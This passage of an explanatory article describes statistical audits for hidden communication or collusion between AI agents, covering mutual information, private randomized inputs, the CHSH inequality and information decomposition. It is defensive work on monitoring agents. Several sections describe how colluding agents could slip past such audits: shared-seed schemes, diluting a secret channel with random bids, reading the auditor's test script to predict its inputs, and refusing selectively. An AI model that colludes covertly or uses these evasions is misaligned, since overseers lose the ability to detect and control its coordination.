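where the sum covers every combination of choices. It is zero exactly when the choices are independent. If two agents each choose high or low with equal probability and always match, each of the two matching combinations has probability ½, compared with ¼ under independence. The mutual information is therefore ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If both bid high 90% of the time and always match, it is only 0.47 bits, because each bid was easier to predict in the first place.

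*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) proposes the mutual information between players' actions as a sign of collusion in games that forbid players to share information. A high value can point an auditor to a suspicious pair, but it does not show that the pair communicated. For example, two players' bids share 1 bit of information whether A sends B its bid or both compute their bids from the same random seed, and the logs from the two cases are statistically identical.

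More data on two agents' choices in a fixed situation cannot show whether they communicated or had a shared cause. *Certifying information flow in multi-agent behaviours* (Akbar, Pusuluk and Müstecaplıoğlu, 2026) points out that shared randomness can reproduce any joint distribution of those choices. For example, someone could draw each pair of bids in advance and give each agent its bid.

### How many rounds an auditor needs

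Weak dependence takes many rounds to detect. A correlation of 0.1 between two fair choices means that they match 55% of the time instead of 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor needs about

(1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 785

independent rounds. The first number in the brackets comes from the false-alarm rate and the second from the chance of detection.

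Ten agents form 45 pairs. If the auditor tests every pair at the 5% level and no agents are connected, about two pairs will still test positive by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 45, which raises the critical value from 1.960 to 3.261 and the number of rounds needed to about 1,700.

Small samples also bias estimates of mutual information upwards. For two unconnected agents with two choices each, the average estimate from 100 rounds is about 0.007 bits, the same as the true value for a correlation of 0.1. The bias grows with the number of possible actions. With 42 equally common actions per agent, it is still about 0.12 bits after 10,000 rounds. An auditor should therefore compare the estimate with the result of the same calculation on data in which no link can exist, such as A's bids from one run paired with B's bids from another.

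That comparison also helps when the rounds are not independent. If two agents each raise their bids gradually over a run, their bids will correlate even if neither knows of the other. The correlation will remain when the auditor pairs one agent's bid with the other's bid from the same round of a different run, which shows that it comes from the common trend. Akbar and colleagues warn that their error bounds do not hold when trials depend on earlier trials, as trials will when agents keep notes.

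### Three agents that look independent in pairs

Testing every pair of agents can miss a link that involves three. Suppose A and B bid high or low at random, and C follows the *exclusive-or* rule, bidding high only when exactly one of the others does.

| A | B | C | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 25% |
| low | high | high | 25% |
| high | low | high | 25% |
| high | high | low | 25% |

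In any two columns, all four combinations of high and low occur equally often, so every pair has zero mutual information. But any two bids determine the third, so half of the eight possible combinations of three bids never occur. The rule therefore can't be detected from logs of only two agents.

An auditor can detect it by counting high bids. Under this rule the number is always even, whereas three independent fair bidders would produce an even number half the time. Akbar and colleagues use a general version of this idea. The auditor codes each two-valued action as +1 or −1 and, for every possible group of agents, computes the average product of their actions. Together these averages determine the joint distribution, so if every agent's own choices are fair, any dependence will make the average nonzero for at least one group.

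Ten agents form 1,013 groups of two or more. Correcting for all of them raises the number of rounds needed to detect an average of 0.1 to about 2,400, which may still be feasible. But the number of groups roughly doubles with each additional agent, as it does with Shapley values.

### Giving each agent a private input

To separate a message from a common cause, the auditor has to intervene. One way is to change the suspected cause, for instance by giving the agents different seeds or base models, and see whether the dependence disappears. This works only for causes the auditor has thought of.

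Private random inputs avoid that limitation. In each round, the auditor tosses a separate coin for each agent and puts the result in that agent's prompt, perhaps as a note that the firm's costs are high or low. The auditor then checks whether B's bid depends on A's note. If it does, information about the note must have reached B, because nothing the agents shared beforehand can contain the result of a later coin toss. The inputs must be new in every round, because B may legitimately infer A's earlier notes from A's earlier bids.

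If B bids high 55% of the time after one result and 45% after the other, the correlation is again 0.1, so the auditor needs about 785 rounds. Akbar and colleagues also give a more cautious bound that holds for independent rounds whatever the agents' bidding habits. With 1,000 rounds for each result, a difference of more than 9.4 percentage points in B's share of high bids shows dependence with at least 95% confidence.

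The method also works when some messages are permitted. Akbar and colleagues start from a declared schedule of who sends messages to whom and when. If A may write to B and B may then write to C, A's action may depend only on A's input, B's action on the inputs of A and B, and C's action on all three. If B has to submit its bid before A's message arrives, B's bid may depend only on B's input. Their theorem lists the inputs that may affect the joint behaviour of each group of agents. A violation therefore identifies the input that leaked and the agents it reached, but not the route, which could have been a shared folder, a tool or a message that the log omits.

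A negative result is less conclusive because it does not rule out a secret line from A to B. A may not mention its costs on that line, B may ignore that information, or B may use it in a way that does not change its overall share of high bids.

### The CHSH inequality

Suppose A and B share a secret series of coin tosses, and each has a private input, 0 or 1. A bids high on heads and low on tails, and secretly tells B its input. B makes the same bid as A unless both inputs are 1, in which case it makes the opposite bid. To anyone who does not know the coin tosses, each agent's bids look random whatever the inputs are, so the previous test does not detect the message. The message affects only how often the two bids match.

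A knows its own input and could use it to change the rate of matching without sending a message, so a rate that depends on A's input does not show that the agents communicated. If neither agent knows the other's input, the *CHSH inequality* limits how the rate can depend on both inputs. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published it in 1969 as a version of an inequality that the physicist John Bell had derived to test whether hidden shared causes could explain the results of quantum experiments.

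For inputs x and y, let E(x, y) be the share of rounds in which the bids match minus the share in which they differ. The score is

S = E(0, 0) + E(0, 1) + E(1, 0) − E(1, 1).

With shared randomness and no communication, S always lies between −2 and 2. To see why, fix everything that the agents share, such as the outcome of a secret coin toss. A then has one planned bid for each of its inputs, A₀ and A₁, and B has B₀ and B₁. Counting a high bid as +1 and a low bid as −1, two bids match when their product is +1. For these plans, the score is

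A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

If B₀ and B₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2. Shared randomness only switches between such plans, so the average must lie between −2 and 2.

With the secret message, the bids always match for the first three combinations of inputs and always differ for the fourth, so S = 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4, the highest possible score.

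| What the agents do | Secret message? | Does B's share of high bids depend on A's input? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the same secret coin | no | no | 2 |
| A always bids high; B bids high only if A's input is 0 | yes | yes | 2 |
| The coin and message scheme described above | yes | no | 4 |
| The same scheme in half the rounds, random bids in the rest | yes | no | 2 |

An auditor therefore needs both tests, since each detects a scheme that the other misses. Neither detects the scheme in the last row, so a score of 2 or less does not rule out communication. A score clearly above 2 can be detected quickly. If the true score is 2.5, about 280 rounds in total give an 80% chance of detecting that it exceeds 2 at the 5% significance level.

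The inequality has eight versions, which differ in how they label the inputs and bids. If the true frequencies satisfy all eight and neither agent's share of high bids depends on the other's input, then some scheme without communication would produce exactly the same frequencies, so no further analysis of them could prove that the agents communicated. Testing other inputs might still reveal a message, since the agents may pass on facts that the auditor's coin tosses do not affect.

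Akbar and colleagues describe a similar test for three agents. A and B each receive a random bit, and C's random bit determines which of the two is the answer. The group gives the answer by making the number of "high" actions even or odd, so every single agent and every pair can look random. Without communication, the group can be right for at most six of the eight combinations of inputs. A message from C to the others lets it be right for all eight. A message from A to B alone does not raise the limit, so the test could miss it even if the agents made the best use of it.

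### What the CHSH test assumes

The inputs must be random and unrelated to whatever the agents share. If the agents can predict the auditor's coin tosses, for example by reading the test script, they can reach a score of 4 without exchanging any messages. Each agent must also receive only its own input.

The auditor has to count every round, including those in which an agent refuses to bid or gives an unusable answer. Suppose the agents use their shared seed to guess A's input, and A refuses to bid whenever the guess is wrong. In the remaining rounds, B knows A's input without having received it. If the auditor discards the refusals, the agents can reach a score of 4. Treating every refusal as a low bid prevents this.

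Agents that share entangled quantum states can exceed the limit of 2 without communicating, with scores up to 2√2, or about 2.83. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents in the same terms, with observations as inputs and shared history as shared randomness, and shows that entanglement allows joint policies that ordinary agents cannot follow without communicating. The limit remains 2 for agents on ordinary computers.

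Nobody appears to have used the test to look for hidden communication between language-model agents, so the bidding example is only an illustration. The closest work is *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024), which combines both kinds of test on simulated automata. The scores ranged from 2.19 to 3.17 and exceeded 2 by a statistically significant margin in every run.

Some studies have calculated the score from language models' answers for a different purpose. *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025) calculates it from models' interpretations of ambiguous words. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025) reports a score of 4 from language models that were asked for ten or eleven sets of answers at a time, and interprets it as a sign of strong quantum entanglement.

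In a published comment, Sienicki (2026) objects that calculating a score from prompts is not a Bell test. The prompt contains the settings, so the model's internal state can depend on them, and the derivation of the limit no longer applies. A score of 4 is also above the quantum maximum, so it cannot be evidence of ordinary quantum entanglement. Sienicki says a proper test needs isolated instances playing the two agents, settings from an outside random source, repeated trials under controlled sampling conditions, and estimates of uncertainty. An auditor would need the same precautions to test for a hidden channel.

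### Redundancy and synergy

*Information decomposition* looks at how the actions of several agents together help to predict some outcome. For two agents' actions X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, it divides the total information into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Information about an outcome is *redundant* if either of two agents' actions provides it alone, and *synergistic* if only the two actions together provide it. If the two agents always make the same fair choice and the outcome copies it, all the information is redundant. Under the exclusive-or rule, the bids of A and B together provide 1 bit of information about C's bid, all of it synergistic.

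*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used this idea to study coordination without messages. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum of their guesses must equal a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They do not know one another's guesses or how many agents there are.

Agents that all reason alike usually fail at this game. If the target is 137 and all ten guess 14, the sum is 140, which is too high. If all ten then guess 13, the sum is 130, which is too low, and they can go back and forth forever. To reach 137, they must make different guesses, such as seven agents guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

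Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a different persona for each agent. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what others might guess and to complement them.

One measure, the *practical criterion*, takes the information that the group's current error provides about its next error and subtracts what each agent's guess provides on its own. Another, *emergence capacity*, estimates how much synergistic information two agents' guesses contain about their next guesses. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error.

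To check that the results did not come from chance or simple habits, Riedl recalculated the measures on shuffled data. Some shuffles swapped guesses between agents in the same round, which destroys stable roles. Others rearranged the rounds in short blocks, which destroys longer patterns over time. Riedl also subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that always guess the midpoint and do not coordinate.

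### What Riedl found

The practical criterion was above its control level in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups, so an auditor could not use this test to decide whether a particular group was coordinating. More groups passed the test for emergence capacity, with 37% passing under the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the instruction to think about others.

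Three agents' guesses predicted the next group error better than the control only in the third condition. Even there, adding the third agent to the best pair barely improved the prediction, which suggests that the agents were mainly aligning with the same feedback. Differences between agents were also most common in this condition. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned a collection of agents into a group with a shared direction and complementary roles. However, the success rate did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither redundancy nor synergy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

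The evidence for synergy depends heavily on the control. Riedl reduced every guess to one of two values in the main analysis, but the table shows a check of emergence capacity that used three. Its figures are p-values, so a small one is evidence that synergy exceeds the control.

| Condition | After removing each agent's trend over time | After removing what midpoint guessing would produce |
|---|---|---|
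| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Under the first control, synergy appears in every condition except the third, and under the second it appears only in the third. Riedl considers the second control stricter, because it removes coordination-free behaviour specific to this game, and attributes the 0.991 to the method's low power with sparse data. That may be right, but an auditor using only the first control would have reached the opposite conclusion from one using only the second.

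Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents solved the game in at most 14% of runs, compared with 51% to 75% for the three larger models. The combined test of the practical criterion was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3, but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B.

None of these results is evidence of a hidden channel. Each agent's prompt contained only its own instructions, its own past guesses and the group feedback. So if the models sampled independently, the guesses in each round were independent given the agents' histories, and their joint probability was the product of the probabilities under each agent's policy. The agents could still develop complementary roles over time because they all responded to the same feedback, so synergy can arise even when the system's record is complete.

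### Disputes over the measures

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This would give a precise meaning to claims that a team is more than the sum of its parts, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate synergy.

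An auditor can measure the information that each of two actions provides alone and the information that they provide together. These three numbers do not determine the four parts of the decomposition, so the auditor also needs a definition of one part. Researchers have proposed many definitions, and some of their requirements contradict one another.

Suppose a payment goes through only if two agents both approve it, and each independently approves half of all payments at random. Their decisions together provide 0.811 bits of information about the outcome, and each alone provides 0.311. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also work through a definition based on what someone could disclose about the two decisions jointly without revealing either one, which gives 0.311 bits of synergy. Synergy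 is therefore either 62% or 38% of the total, depending on the definition. Under the first definition, agents can have redundancy even when they decide independently, as Riedl and Rosas point out.

The theory also does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to look. A full decomposition becomes unmanageable with six or more agents, so researchers use pairs, triples or summary scores instead. The practical criterion, one such score, subtracts redundant information once for every agent that has it, so a negative value does not rule out synergy. Riedl and Rosas recommend that researchers report all these choices, try at least one alternative for the main ones, and check that their program gives the right answer for simple cases such as exclusive-or.

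They also consider the objection that simpler measures would be enough. They accept that ordinary mutual information is useful and present the decomposition mainly as a way to interpret such measures. But they say that various robustness checks confirm the results of the guessing game, which is too strong a claim given the conflicting results with three values.

Their most important warning for an audit is that synergy in observed data does not reveal its cause. They recommend randomising a possible cause, as the guessing experiment did with the prompts. To look for a hidden channel in that game, an auditor could fix the group feedback in advance and privately tell one agent, in randomly chosen rounds, to raise its guess by ten. The feedback would then carry no information about the instruction, so if the other agents' guesses depended on the instruction, those agents must have learned of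 it by another route.
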